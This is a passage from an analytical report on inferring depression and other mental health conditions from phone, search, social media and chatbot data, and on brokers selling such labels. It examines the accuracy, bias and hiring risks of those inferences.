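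Wang and colleagues report the opposite pattern on computers, where people with higher scores for physical symptoms, such as tiredness and poor sleep, spent less time on news, shopping and adult sites. The researchers constructed this score to be independent of overall severity, which had no clear link with any computer measure. The group with more symptoms spent slightly more time on news and shopping on their computers, though those differences could easily be chance.

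The researchers suggest that a tired person can use a phone in bed but has to sit up to use a computer. They did not measure effort, so this is only a plausible explanation. Their results give a reason to distrust a single "screen time" figure, because it mixes activities and devices that may have different links with depression. A model tested on one device may not work on another, as is also true of different social networks.

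### What the difference says about one applicant

The difference in night-time phone use is probably real, but it is nearly useless for judging an individual. If the shares in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, night-time share alone would separate the groups with an AUC of only about 0.59. Even this figure overstates how well the measure works, because the comparison leaves out everyone whose average score fell between 5 and 10.

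If a firm flagged every applicant whose night-time share was above the midpoint between the two averages, it would, on the same assumption, flag about 57% of the people with more symptoms and 43% of those with few. If 7.4% of the applicants were depressed, as in the national survey, about 9.5% of the flagged applicants would be depressed. Learning that an applicant is often on her phone at night should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of whether she is depressed.

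Combining all 13 measures helps only a little. The models of Wang and colleagues explained between 3% and 10% of the variation in symptom scores (a marginal R-squared of 0.03 to 0.10). Behaviour alone explained less, because the models also included age, gender, income and whether someone is a morning or evening person. In the model of overall severity, moving all of a person's phone use from day to night would raise the predicted score by about as much as the average gap between men and women. The percentages describe how well the models fitted the study's own participants, so they don't show how well the models would work on new people.

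When the models included a personal baseline for each participant, estimated from that person's questionnaires, they explained 42% to 76% of the variation. Most of that gain came from knowing how the person usually answers the PHQ-9, which an employer would not normally know about a new applicant.

### Tracking change in one person

Balliu and colleagues tested how much a personal baseline helps. They studied students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had symptoms of depression or anxiety and were receiving online support or clinical care. The main analysis covered 183 students who were followed for up to 40 weeks and had completed at least five depression assessments, scored from 0 to 100. An app recorded their location, screen use and calls. The researchers turned these records into 1,325 features, many of which compared a student's recent behaviour with their earlier habits,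 such as sleep over the past week with sleep over the past month.

They then built three kinds of model. Each learned from the first 70% of every student's scores and predicted the remaining 30%.

- A single model for everyone explained less than 5% of the variation in later scores.
- A shared model that also had a separate starting level for each student explained 30% to 46%.
- Separate models for each student, which could give the same behaviour a different meaning for different people, explained 37% to 66%.

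The first model did badly even though it was trained on earlier data from the same students. A model that scores people who were not in its training data would not have that advantage.

It did so badly because depression was linked to different behaviour in different students. One student visited fewer places when more depressed, with a strong correlation of −0.65. Some students divided their time among places more evenly when more depressed, and others less evenly. Across the whole group these relationships mostly cancelled out, and the strongest correlation between any behaviour and depression was 0.07, for waking time. Tracking one person avoids much of this problem. If the applicant used to be asleep by midnight and has been awake at 3 a.m. since the spring, the change is more informative than the hour itself, which might be normal for somebody else.

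The highest figures need some caution. Students completed an assessment only about every ten days, so Balliu and colleagues filled the gaps by drawing a smooth curve through the scores, and a smooth curve is easier to predict. The personal models explained 66% with one such curve, but 37% when the researchers carried the last score forward instead. Phone data improved the predictions, but much of the personal models' advantage over the single model came from knowing each student's usual level of depression.

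A personal model needs months of behavioural data and repeated depression scores from the same person. A mental health app that gives its users questionnaires could have both. An ordinary platform may have years of behavioural data but no scores, so it could detect that the applicant's behaviour at night had changed without knowing what the change means for her mood. Wang and colleagues also looked at changes within individuals and found that people reported somewhat more severe symptoms in periods when they used their phones at night more than usual. They call this analysis exploratory because most participants' symptoms hardly changed over the six months.

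Some small studies have classified strangers more successfully. *A Fast and Minimal System to Identify Depression Using Smartphones* (Ahmed and Ahmed, 2023) used only a week of app-use records from 100 students in Bangladesh. Its best model identified 42 of the 51 students who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, and 75% of the students it flagged were in that group. But about half the students scored that high, 87% were men, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts during the pandemic. Kadirvelu and colleagues tested their model on London school pupils whose data had not been used to train it. The average of its sensitivity and specificity was 0.71 for general mental health difficulties, but the model also used the pupils' own ratings of their mood, sleep and loneliness.

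The Bangladeshi study is more worrying for how it collected the data. Android phones keep a detailed record of app use for several days, and once a student consented, the researchers' app could retrieve the previous week's record in about a second. Software with that permission can produce a score without first monitoring someone for weeks.

### Search histories

Search histories record what people typed and when, including things they might never post. In 2020, Michael Birnbaum's group in New York published two early studies that used searches from patients with confirmed diagnoses. One of them, *Utilizing Machine Learning on Internet Search Activity to Support the Diagnostic Process* (Birnbaum, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), compared the Google searches of 42 people with schizophrenia and related disorders with those of 74 healthy volunteers. A model using searches from the four weeks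 before each patient's first psychiatric hospitalisation reached an AUC of 0.74. It identified only about half of the patients and wrongly flagged about one in seven volunteers. A second model, built to recognise the weeks before a relapse, reached an AUC of 0.71.

*Identifying emerging mental illness utilizing search engine activity* (Birnbaum, Wen and colleagues, 2020) compared the searches of 38 people with mood disorders, 33 of whom had major depression, in the year before their first hospitalisation with those of 31 healthy volunteers. It did not build a model to classify individuals. The people with mood disorders searched less than half as often as the volunteers. They used more words about sadness and death and more first-person pronouns, much as depressed people do in their posts. They were also six years younger on average than the volunteers and had three years less education,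 so some of the difference in wording may be unrelated to illness.

The two studies disagree on at least one sign. Patients with psychotic disorders used more words about anger and perception before a relapse, but fewer during part of the period before a first hospitalisation. Language may change differently before the two events, or the samples may have been too small to give stable results. A vendor could not safely treat searches containing angry words as a warning sign.

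Loch and Kotov (2025) conclude in *Promises and Pitfalls of Internet Search Data in Mental Health* that the clinical accuracy of search data is still undetermined. They screened 1,184 publications and found only nine that linked individuals' searches to their mental state. Most of the nine had 100 participants or fewer, whereas training an accurate language model takes thousands of observations. *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026) used Google search histories to predict what people know, a different task from inferring illness. The researchers removed identifying information and exact times, but still withheld the data from public release because they could not rule out that someone might re-identify the participants.

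Searches that seem revealing can mislead. Loch and Kotov describe a study of 43 patients hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour, in which some of the suicide-related searches were about a television series showing at the time. A search for the side effects of an antidepressant might come from a patient, her sister or a pharmacy student.

### Video viewing and ADHD

There is even less evidence for inferring ADHD from phone use or video viewing. The review *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* found little work on ADHD, mainly on monitoring symptoms. It describes a pilot study of college students that predicted some self-reported symptoms fairly accurately, but monitoring symptoms is a different task from identifying which strangers have ADHD.

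Google's downloadable account archive can include the YouTube videos a person has watched, but watching videos about ADHD is poor evidence of having it, because parents, teachers and curious people watch them too. Viewers' comments are more revealing. For *FocusView* (2025), researchers collected over 7,000 comments on ADHD-related videos on TikTok and YouTube, and identified viewers who had disclosed their ADHD by searching for phrases such as "my ADHD."

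### Entries that almost disclose a condition

A phone also holds information its owner never meant to publish. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested what language models could learn from it. They recruited 465 adults in the US, who installed an app and gave it access to their calendar, contacts, current location and at least ten photos, plus reminders on iPhones. The app favoured photos likely to be sensitive, such as screenshots and pictures in folders with names like "private." The researchers then used two openly available models from Meta's Llama family to search for sensitive facts, including medical diagnoses. The software took under three minutes on average to choose five inferences for each participant, who then rated them.

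Mental health accounted for 2.6% of the inferences, or about 60. The model inferred that one participant had ADHD and took Concerta, a drug prescribed mainly for that condition. The participant's calendar contained a note about side effects and an event called "Happy 2 Months on Concerta." Another participant's calendar listed frequent appointments with a counsellor and a psychiatrist, and a third listed therapists' names and the dates of online sessions. The participants rated these inferences accurate.

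The 2.6% does not measure how many phones contain such entries. Participants saw only five inferences each, so one about money or religion could displace one about therapy. The researchers also had no independent diagnoses, so they could not count the conditions the model missed.

These entries nearly disclose the condition. The model did not need to learn how people with ADHD behave, because the participant had written down the name of the drug. Although night-time phone use is a weak predictor, someone whose calendar names her psychiatrist is still exposed. A regulator who asks a vendor only for its model's AUC could miss this risk, and should also ask which calendars, photos and messages the software can read.

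Data that nearly discloses a condition can still mislead. Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate, another 16.7% as somewhat accurate, and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. These ratings cover every topic, so the rate for mental health could be higher or lower. Some inferences were about the wrong person or were out of date. One participant explained that something had been true of her in the past but no longer was. Similarly, a parent's calendar may list a child's psychiatric appointments, and a therapy session from five years ago is weak evidence of someone's health today.

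The model also stated conclusions drawn from weak clues as confidently as those drawn from strong ones. It inferred from a screenshot of a post about post-traumatic stress that the participant or someone close to them had experienced trauma. The participant rated this inference as accurate, but many people save such posts out of interest or to send to a friend. A recruiter who saw only the conclusion could not tell whether it was based on a prescription or a screenshot of a post.

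Radway and colleagues built their system to imitate what advertising companies could do, and it is not evidence that any company runs a similar one. But the access it needs is common. In early 2026, Google's app store listed Facebook and Instagram as collecting calendar data, and all five of the most popular social media apps as collecting photos.

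## How often the label is wrong, and for whom

Few people note the name of their medication in a calendar, so an employer would usually have to rely on a model's statistical estimate of whether someone has a mental health condition. Researchers have mostly measured the accuracy of these models on hospital patients, forum members and users of mental health apps, and the same models do much worse on job applicants.

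### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 80 of them have depression. This 8% base rate is close to the national figure for a major depressive episode in the past year.

The Facebook model built by Eichstaedt and colleagues had an AUC of 0.69. Suppose an employer used a model like it and chose a threshold with a specificity of 90%, so that the software wrongly flagged one in ten of the applicants without depression. To estimate the sensitivity, assume that the scores of people with and without depression follow two normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal spread. The distance between the two averages is then

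√2 × Φ⁻¹(0.69) ≈ 0.70 standard deviations

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share of a normal curve into a position on it. The threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average for people without depression, and so 0.58 above the average for people with it. About 28% of a normal curve lies beyond that point, which makes the sensitivity about 28%.

- Rightly flagged: 80 × 0.28 ≈ 22
- Wrongly flagged: 920 × 0.10 = 92
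- Missed: 80 − 22 = 58

Only about one in five of the 114 flagged applicants has depression. Of the 886 the software did not flag, 6.5% have it, so the employer learns very little from the absence of a flag.

The chatbot model from Tieleman and colleagues is far better at ranking people. At its published threshold, it has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 64%. Among 1,000 applicants, 80 of whom have depression, it would correctly flag about 74 (80 × 0.92) and wrongly flag about 331 (920 × 0.36). It would miss six people with depression, but only about 18% of its flags would be correct.

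The 91% from the company's own test reflects a much higher base rate, about 80%:

(0.92 × 0.80) / (0.92 × 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.20) ≈ 0.91

An employer who relied on that 91% would be wrong about four in five of the applicants flagged.

The threshold also matters a lot. The table applies four pairs of figures to the same 1,000 applicants. The third row again assumes normal curves. The last row uses a study by Shin and colleagues, cited by Tieleman and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 read the diary entries of 91 users of a mental health app.

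| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts | 28% | 90% | 22 | 92 | 20% |
| Chatbot conversations, published threshold | 92% | 64% | 74 | 331 | 18% |
| Chatbot conversations, stricter threshold | 65% | 90% | 52 | 92 | 36% |
| App diary entries | 62% | 95% | 50 | 46 | 52% |

When a condition is uncommon, the share of correct flags depends heavily on specificity. At a sensitivity of 92%, specificity would have to be 98% for four in five flags to be correct. The diary study's specificity of 95% is uncertain because it comes from so few people. If the true figure were 90%, the share of correct flags would fall from 52% to 35%.

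These calculations assume that a model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when it is used on job applicants. They could improve, since applicants without depression are probably healthier than the chatbot users who scored below the cut-off, and so easier to tell apart from depressed people. But the chatbot model placed 10 of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms in the moderate range or above, so it often misjudges healthy people too. The base rate also has to match what the model predicts. The chatbot model predicts whether someone reaches the PHQ-9 cut-off, which 13.1% of Americans do, and at that rate about 28% of its flags would be right.

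The two models are fairly typical. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 50 datasets of spoken or written language. On average, the models identified 76% of the people with depression, and 78% of the people they flagged had it. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.71, which implies a specificity of about 66%. That figure is approximate because different studies reported different measures. If a model with those figures screened the 1,000 applicants, about 16% of the people it flagged would have depression.

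### How researchers made the label

All of these figures depend on the researchers' labels being correct, and most studies use weak labels. He, He and Liu (2026), in *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data*, reviewed 136 journal articles published since 2021. In 76.5% of them, the label came from the platform itself, such as the forum where someone posted, a hashtag, or a statement like "I have depression." Only 5.1% used questionnaires and 4.4% used clinical or administrative records.

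Weak labels tend to make a model look better. Phiri, Makowa and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning*, combined 36 studies. The average correlation between predictions and depression was 0.47 in studies that used a questionnaire or diagnostic criteria, and 0.72 in studies that relied on people's own statements or did not explain their labels. A likely reason is that people who announce a diagnosis also write about being depressed, which makes them much easier to identify than an applicant who has told nobody.

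Phiri and colleagues conclude from the overall average of 0.63 that social media text predicts depression well. That average mixes the two kinds of study, and Phiri and colleagues often took the best result when a study tested several models. The 0.47 is more relevant to an employer, and it is probably still too high.

In *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, De Choudhury (2025) describes how she, Ernala and others trained models on three common substitutes for a diagnosis, including people's public statements that they have a condition. The models did well on data like their training data but poorly on patients whose condition clinicians had assessed. De Choudhury, one of the field's founders, had led the early Twitter study of depression.

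A dataset's name can be misleading. In *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, Chen (2026) traced the posts in DepSeverity, a dataset used to test how well models judge the severity of depression, and found that all of them came from an older dataset about stress. The posts were from forums on subjects such as homelessness, domestic violence and anxiety, and none of the forums was about depression. In a second dataset, 9% of the posts contained a marker showing that text had been removed or deleted. Human annotators had still labelled these posts, usually as "not depression" when the posts showed no sign of it, so a model could gain accuracy by labelling very short posts "not depression".

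Chen also asked three current language models to rate the severity of depression in posts from both datasets. When asked directly, they rated 47% to 77% of the posts as more severe than the human annotators had. The two larger models overrated severity less when asked to reason first, but they missed more of the severe posts. An employer who asked a general-purpose model about an applicant's writing could therefore get many false alarms, though the test covered single posts and not whole applications.

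Questionnaires are better than self-declared labels, but people do not always fill them in carefully. Tieleman and colleagues found contradictions between transcripts and questionnaire scores for a third of the users who scored in the minimal range. They also found that 7.1% of users gave the same answer to every question. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be people who had symptoms but did not report them on the form, which counts in the model's favour. However, people who download a mental health app and then report almost no symptoms are an unusual group.

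A regulator or auditor should ask a vendor who decided which people in its test were depressed, and how. "Clinically validated" means little if clinicians rated the posts without assessing the people who wrote them.

### Whether the test group resembles applicants

Cao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*, assessed 47 studies for bias and found none with a fully representative sample of social media users or posts. Nearly two-thirds of the studies used Twitter, and more than 90% used English text. About 80% chose their samples by convenience or by searching for keywords such as "depression." Keyword searches leave out people who never mention their mental health, and many job applicants would be in that group.

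The review also found basic technical problems. Eight of the 47 studies did not properly separate the data used to build the model from the data used to test it, or did not explain how the data were separated. In 27 studies, the researchers neither took steps to handle negation nor used a model that could handle it by itself, so their software might have treated "not happy" much like "happy." About a quarter relied on measures such as plain accuracy without accounting for the imbalance between depressed and other users. In the pool of 1,000 applicants, software that called everyone healthy would be 92% accurate.

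A useful check is to compare a model with a rule that flags every user. In the Ash test, that rule would have scored 0.89 on F1, and the model scored 0.92. The model's AUC shows that it had learned far more than this small gap suggests, but a buyer who saw only the 0.92 could not know that.

### Another platform, another year

A model can also fail when it is used on a different platform, because people write differently there. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained language models to sort posts into depression, anxiety, stress and normal. The AUC was about 0.98 on held-back posts from the same collection. For the three models that had not been trained on the new test data, the AUC fell to 0.64–0.69 on Reddit comments and about 0.60 on tweets.

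The models also became badly overconfident. On familiar data, the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was about 6 percentage points. It grew to about 20 points on Reddit and 50 on Twitter. Adjusting the models' confidence using a small sample of labelled posts from the new platform closed most of this gap, but the models still ranked posts just as poorly. Training them further on the same sample improved the ranking, raising the AUC by 0.22 on average. A vendor that has only adjusted its percentages for a new platform may therefore not have fixed the more serious problem of poor ranking.

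Accuracy also fell partly because the Reddit and Twitter datasets recorded emotions, which Pall and Yadav converted into conditions, counting sadness as depression and anger as stress. The training posts were also several times longer than the comments and tweets. Because the platform, the length and the meaning of the labels all changed at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

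*Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) reports that a classifier of depressive symptoms gave confident symptom scores to tweets of sports banter, even though it had scored about 0.9 on F1 in its original test. Its training data contained only sentences with symptoms, not ordinary talk. This matters for hiring because most of an applicant's posts are ordinary talk.

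*An in-depth exploration of machine learning methods for mental health state detection* found very few studies that tested a model on independent data or data from a later period, and He and colleagues found such testing inconsistent. Later testing matters because phone habits, slang and platforms change. For example, a model trained on people's movements during the pandemic may have learned a link between staying at home and mental health that was specific to 2020. A vendor should therefore be able to show results from after the model was built.

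### Race and the language of depression

A model's average accuracy can hide the fact that it works for one group and hardly at all for another. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, studied the Facebook posts of 868 Americans who had filled in the PHQ-9. Half were Black and half White, matched by age and gender. They trained one model on each group's posts and tested both models on both groups. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual depression scores.

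| Model trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The first model explained about 15% of the variation in scores among White participants and less than 2% among Black participants. A model trained only on Black participants' posts predicted their scores no better, so the usual remedy of adding training data from the group with less accurate predictions may not be enough to close the gap.

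Rai and colleagues found some of the best-known signs of depression only among White participants. The more depressed these participants were, the more they used "I," "me" and "my," and the more they wrote about worthlessness or being an outsider. Black participants used these first-person words more often overall, whether or not they were depressed. A model that treats "I" as a warning sign could therefore give healthy Black applicants higher depression scores, though the researchers did not test for that error.

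They suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black people, or may show in ways the study did not measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that the setting could explain the result, because Facebook posts are quite public and people who face racism have extra reason to keep distress for private conversations. He added that the study used an older language model trained on books and Wikipedia, and that newer models might interpret Black writers' language more accurately.

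His explanation is plausible but still needs testing. If it is right, private chats carry the signal that public posts lack. Tieleman and colleagues, who have such chats, acknowledge that models can work unevenly across groups and call for results by subgroup before anyone uses theirs on a wider population. Either way, his reply doesn't solve the problem for a screening product that reads public posts. If a score carried no information about depression in some group, the share of flags that were correct would fall to that group's rate of depression. If that rate were 8%, eleven or twelve people would be wrongly labelled for each one labelled correctly.

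### Phone sensors and unemployment

Phone data has a similar problem. The main result of a 2021 paper is its title, *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well to large demographically heterogeneous samples*. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues investigated why in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* (2024). They collected location, screen unlocks and estimated sleep from 650 Americans over 16 weeks, and trained a model to recognise scores of 10 or more on the PHQ-8. The model's AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing.

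The model tended to rank healthy people too high for depression risk if they were unemployed, older, Black or had low incomes, and to rank depressed people too low if they had jobs or high incomes. The researchers calculated how often it correctly ranked a relatively healthy member of one group below a depressed person from the other groups. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but the model was right only 38% of the time for healthy unemployed people and 42% for healthy people with family incomes under $20,000. It ranked depressed people who had jobs above healthy people from other groups only 43% of the time, and depressed people with family incomes of $100,000 or more only 45% of the time.

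The same behaviour was associated with less depression in some groups and more in others. Regular daily movement was associated with less depression among employed people and more among people on disability benefits. Adler and colleagues suggest that a poor person may travel for stressful reasons, such as dealing with a benefits office, or may have had a job in the pandemic that carried a risk of infection. More phone use in the morning was associated with less depression at ages 18 to 25 and more at 65 to 74. A single model can use only one of these opposing associations, and it tends to be the one that fits the majority.

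Some groups were small (43 participants were uninsured and 22 were aged 65 to 74), and 82% of participants were White. The shifts in scores were also small. After the researchers accounted for other characteristics, a healthy unemployed person's score was about 0.03 higher than a healthy employed person's on a scale from 0 to 1. But because the model is weak, even small shifts can change who ranks above whom.

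Mistaking the routines of unemployment for depression is a particular problem in hiring, because many applicants are unemployed. A model that makes this error would rate them lower for being out of work.

Adler and colleagues also tried personalised models, which raised the AUC to 0.68. But using each person's first questionnaire result as the prediction for every later date gave an AUC above 0.80. A vendor that advertises a personalised model should show that the model beats this simple rule.

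### Are weak models harmless?

One could argue that models this inaccurate pose no threat. An employer who tried one would find that most of its flags were wrong and stop using it. A flag also reveals little about any individual, since in the Facebook example it raises the estimated chance that someone has depression only from 8% to about 20%.

The second point is correct, and it is a good reason not to treat a flag as knowledge of someone's health. The first assumes employers would find out how weak the model is. They are more likely to see a vendor's figure, such as the 91% from the chatbot company's own users or an AUC of 0.98 from familiar data, than results from a test on their own applicants.

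A weak score can also do a lot of damage when software uses it to rank people instead of flagging them. Suppose an employer ranks the 1,000 applicants by depression score and shortlists those with the lowest scores. The table again assumes normal curves, and also assumes that nothing else affects the ranking.

| Score used | Depressed applicants in a shortlist of 500 | Depressed applicants in a shortlist of 100 |
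|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 40 | 8 |
| AUC 0.55 (phone sensors) | 35 | 6 |
| AUC 0.69 (Facebook posts) | 21 | 2 |

With an AUC of 0.69, applicants with depression are about half as likely as the others to reach the longer shortlist, and about a quarter as likely to reach the shorter one. The effect would be smaller if the score were one of many factors in the ranking. Some depressed applicants would lose their place even with the phone model.

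The argument also leaves out the people the model wrongly flags. If the employer rejects everyone flagged in the Facebook example, it turns away 92 applicants without depression along with 22 who have it. The 92 are rejected for an illness they don't have, and any legal protection helps them only if they learn of the label. Recruiters judging separately would tend to make mistakes about different applicants, but if several employers bought the same score, they could all reject the same people. The accuracy studies contain no evidence that this has happened.

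Greater accuracy would not remove the harm either. At the same specificity of 90%, the chatbot model would still wrongly flag 92 applicants and would correctly flag 52 people with depression instead of 22. An employer that rejected everyone flagged would then turn away more people, including more than twice as many with depression.

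## How mental health labels are sold

An employer that wanted to reject applicants over a mental health label could run a model to infer the label or buy it. Companies in the US have sold mental health labels for years, mainly to advertisers, and many of those labels did not come from a model.

Some labels come from a person's own disclosure, for example in a therapy app's sign-up questionnaire. Others come from related behavior that a company observed, such as a visit to a therapy website, which the person might have made for a friend. A model infers others, with some rate of error. The table shows where labels usually arise and what they are attached to.

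| Source | How the company knows | What the label is attached to |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy app's questionnaire | Disclosed by the user | An account and email address |
| Tracker on a health website | Observed | A browser or device, sometimes an email address |
| Browser extension that copies chats | Disclosed, but to the chatbot | A browser, though the chat may contain a name |
| Phone location data | Observed | A phone's advertising ID |
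| Advertising segment | Observed or inferred, often unclear which | Device and browser IDs |
| Broker's list or score | Disclosed, observed or inferred, often unclear which | In some cases a name and postal address |

An advertising ID is a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. It contains no name, but this gives limited protection. According to The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026), brokers can hold a person's advertising ID, home internet address and smart TV identifier in files that typically also include a name, home address and Social Security number. A company with such a file could identify the owner of a phone that carries a mental health label.

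### Apps that passed on what users told them

In 2023 and 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled cases against three health companies that had given users' information to advertising platforms.

BetterHelp, an online therapy service, asked new users about their mental health and promised to keep their answers private. But the FTC alleged that it gave users' email addresses, IP addresses and some questionnaire information, including whether they had been in therapy before, to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, which went towards refunds.

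Cerebral offered online treatment for conditions such as depression, anxiety and ADHD. According to the FTC, tracking tools on its website and apps sent information on nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. The information included names, contact details and prescription histories. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million, including about $5 million for refunds over its cancellation practices and a $2 million civil penalty.

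GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, paid a $1.5 million penalty after the FTC alleged that it had shared details of users' medications and health conditions with Facebook, Google, Criteo and others. In one instance, it uploaded contact details of people who had bought particular drugs so that Facebook could find their profiles and show them health advertisements. The FTC's examples were drugs for heart disease and blood pressure, but a list of people taking antidepressants would work the same way.

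Most of this information was disclosed or observed, so it was probably more reliable than a model's guess. It was also easy to link to real people, because an email address is often enough to find someone's social media account. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Private Health Information You Share with Mental Health Apps* cites BetterHelp as an example of private medical data being sold. The FTC described the case slightly differently, saying the company handed over its users' data to advertise its own service.

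BetterHelp also used what it knew about its users to have Facebook find similar people. Facebook's software chose people who had told BetterHelp nothing, because they resembled users who had told it about their therapy. That is close to a mental health inference, even if nobody called it one. One person's disclosure can therefore help a company draw conclusions about somebody else.

### Chatbot conversations

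Some browser extensions, which are small programs added to a web browser, can read every page the user opens. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that a free extension called Urban VPN Proxy was copying its users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. The extension and related ones from the same publisher had more than 8 million users in total. The publisher stated in its privacy policy that it shared data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker, for marketing analysis.

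Koi did not show that anyone had used these conversations to label people as depressed or anxious. But models estimate depression best from text like chats about symptoms. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that removing names would help only partly.

Chatbot companies can also use conversations for advertising without selling them. In December 2025, Meta began using people's chats with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements, but said it would not use conversations about health this way. When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said it would not sell users' data to advertisers or place advertisements near conversations about health or mental health.

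These promises cover different things. A company can follow a rule about where advertisements appear and still keep a record that a user seemed depressed, or let that record affect what she sees later. A regulator should ask about both. Users may also struggle to stop companies from selling or sharing their data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, examined how 38 companies let people opt out. According to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Meta Make it Hard for Users to Stop Data Sales* (2026), OpenAI was among those the group criticised for making control difficult. That finding concerns personal data in general and is not evidence that OpenAI sells health labels.

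### From a page view to a segment

Most websites that carry advertisements sell the space by auction while the page loads. The Markup's *From Heavy Purchasers of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression Prone* (2023) describes what could happen when someone with a depressed friend opens a news article about depression. The site's advertising platform offers the space to bidders, along with details of the page and the reader's IP address, advertising ID and often approximate location. A bidder working for a drug company matches the ID to a segment of people interested in depression and wins the auction. An advertisement for an antidepressant appears milliseconds later.

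The reader in this example is not depressed, and the drug company never needs her name. The segment records only an interest, possibly inferred from similar articles she read earlier. An advertiser who mistakenly targets her loses a fraction of a cent, but an employer who took the same segment as a sign of illness would be wrong about her health.

The Markup's main evidence was a file of about 650,000 segments that Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher at Cracked Labs, had found on the website of Xandr, Microsoft's advertising platform. Each row gave a segment's name and its supplier. There were 93 suppliers, and companies owned by Oracle accounted for 36% of the segments. Thousands of the rows concerned sensitive subjects, including several related to mental health:

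- people with a "propensity" for depression, or likely symptoms of it
- people connected with depression medications
- people with an ADHD diagnosis, including a recent one in adulthood
- a target list for Vyvanse, an ADHD drug, with a note not to use it in Colorado
- people grouped under neuroticism, with names such as "Easily Deflated" and "Stress Reactors"

The segment names give only a rough idea of where the suppliers got their information. "Propensity" suggests a model and "diagnosis" suggests a medical source, but a supplier could have inferred the diagnosis from purchases or web visits. The neuroticism segments don't name an illness, but they are closely related to the "emotional stability" scores in hiring tests, because psychologists use that term for the opposite end of the same personality trait.

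The file listed no individuals, so it could not show how many people were in each segment or how many of them belonged there. It dated from May 2021, and Microsoft removed it after The Markup asked about it. Experian, one of the suppliers, said the segments The Markup had asked it about were outdated and no longer available. The file is good evidence that companies offered these labels to advertisers in 2021, but weaker evidence of what they offer now.

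Segments designed for marketing to groups can end up in a named person's file. Paul Bowers, a reader of The Markup, asked the supermarket chain Food Lion for the data it held on him. The file described his household as "Tough Times," an Experian segment for older people on low incomes, although he said that he and his wife were doing fairly well. Experian told The Markup that it never shares information about individuals with any organisation. A depression segment could end up in a named person's file in the same way, though The Markup did not find a case of this.

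The cost of using segments has since fallen for some advertisers. The Trade Desk, which runs a platform for buying advertisements, used to charge for each segment separately. In September 2025 it began charging 3.3% or 4.4% of the cost of an advertisement in one buying mode and nothing extra in another, according to PPC Land's *Data broker*. The Trade Desk said advertisers who bought outside data had previously spent close to 20% of their media costs on that data.

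### A student's attempt to buy mental health data

An advertiser that uses a segment can usually only show advertisements to the people in it, whereas a broker's customer may get the list of people. In the autumn of 2021, Joanne Kim, an undergraduate at Duke University, set out to learn how easy such lists were to buy. She found 34 brokers through web searches such as "mental health data for sale," and other companies referred her to three more. She told the brokers she was a researcher with a budget of $2,500.

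In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data*, Kim (2023) reports that 26 of the 37 brokers replied, eight of them only with automated messages. Eleven were willing and apparently able to sell the data she wanted, and ten of those stayed in contact long enough for her to study them closely. She identifies them by number because confidentiality obligations prevented her from naming them.

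Between them, the ten brokers advertised data on people with depression, anxiety, ADHD, insomnia and bipolar disorder. They could combine it with details such as age, ethnicity, religion, credit score and whether there were children in the home. Broker 4 offered names and postal addresses, and its lists included "Anxiety Sufferers" and "Consumers with Clinical Depression in the United States." Its lists also covered panic disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and personality disorder.

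Some of the labels were openly inferred. Kim's inventory of what the brokers offered includes scores for a person's likelihood of depression and of anxiety. These scores are the clearest evidence that mental health inferences have been offered for sale, as well as records of diagnoses or purchases.

Prices varied widely, as the table shows.

| What the broker offered | Price |
|---|---|
| "Ailment Contacts" | $275 per 1,000 records, minimum 5,000 |
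| Records from another broker | $0.20 each for 10,000, or $0.06 each for 435,780 |
| Annual licence | $20,000, later reduced to $15,000 |
| Counts of prescriptions filled in an area | $30,000, or over $100,000 with demographic data |
| Another broker's products | $75,000 to $100,000 |

The price of the cheapest offer is a little uncertain. Kim's summary lists $275 for 5,000 records, but the fuller account lists $275 for 1,000, which would make the smallest order $1,375. Either amount would be trivial for a large company.

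All ten brokers asked what Kim wanted the data for. She saw little sign that they checked her answers, although one representative claimed to have researched her before a call. A company outside the ten refused to help her and did not explain why.

Three of the ten brokers required a sample of the letter she would send to the people on the list. Her first draft for broker 4 mentioned that someone at the address might have been diagnosed with depression or anxiety. The broker rejected it for mentioning ailments, so she wrote a version that offered only "mental health community resources." Nothing seemed to ensure that a buyer would send the approved letter, or any letter, so the rule did more to keep recipients from learning why they were on the list than to control how the buyer used the list.

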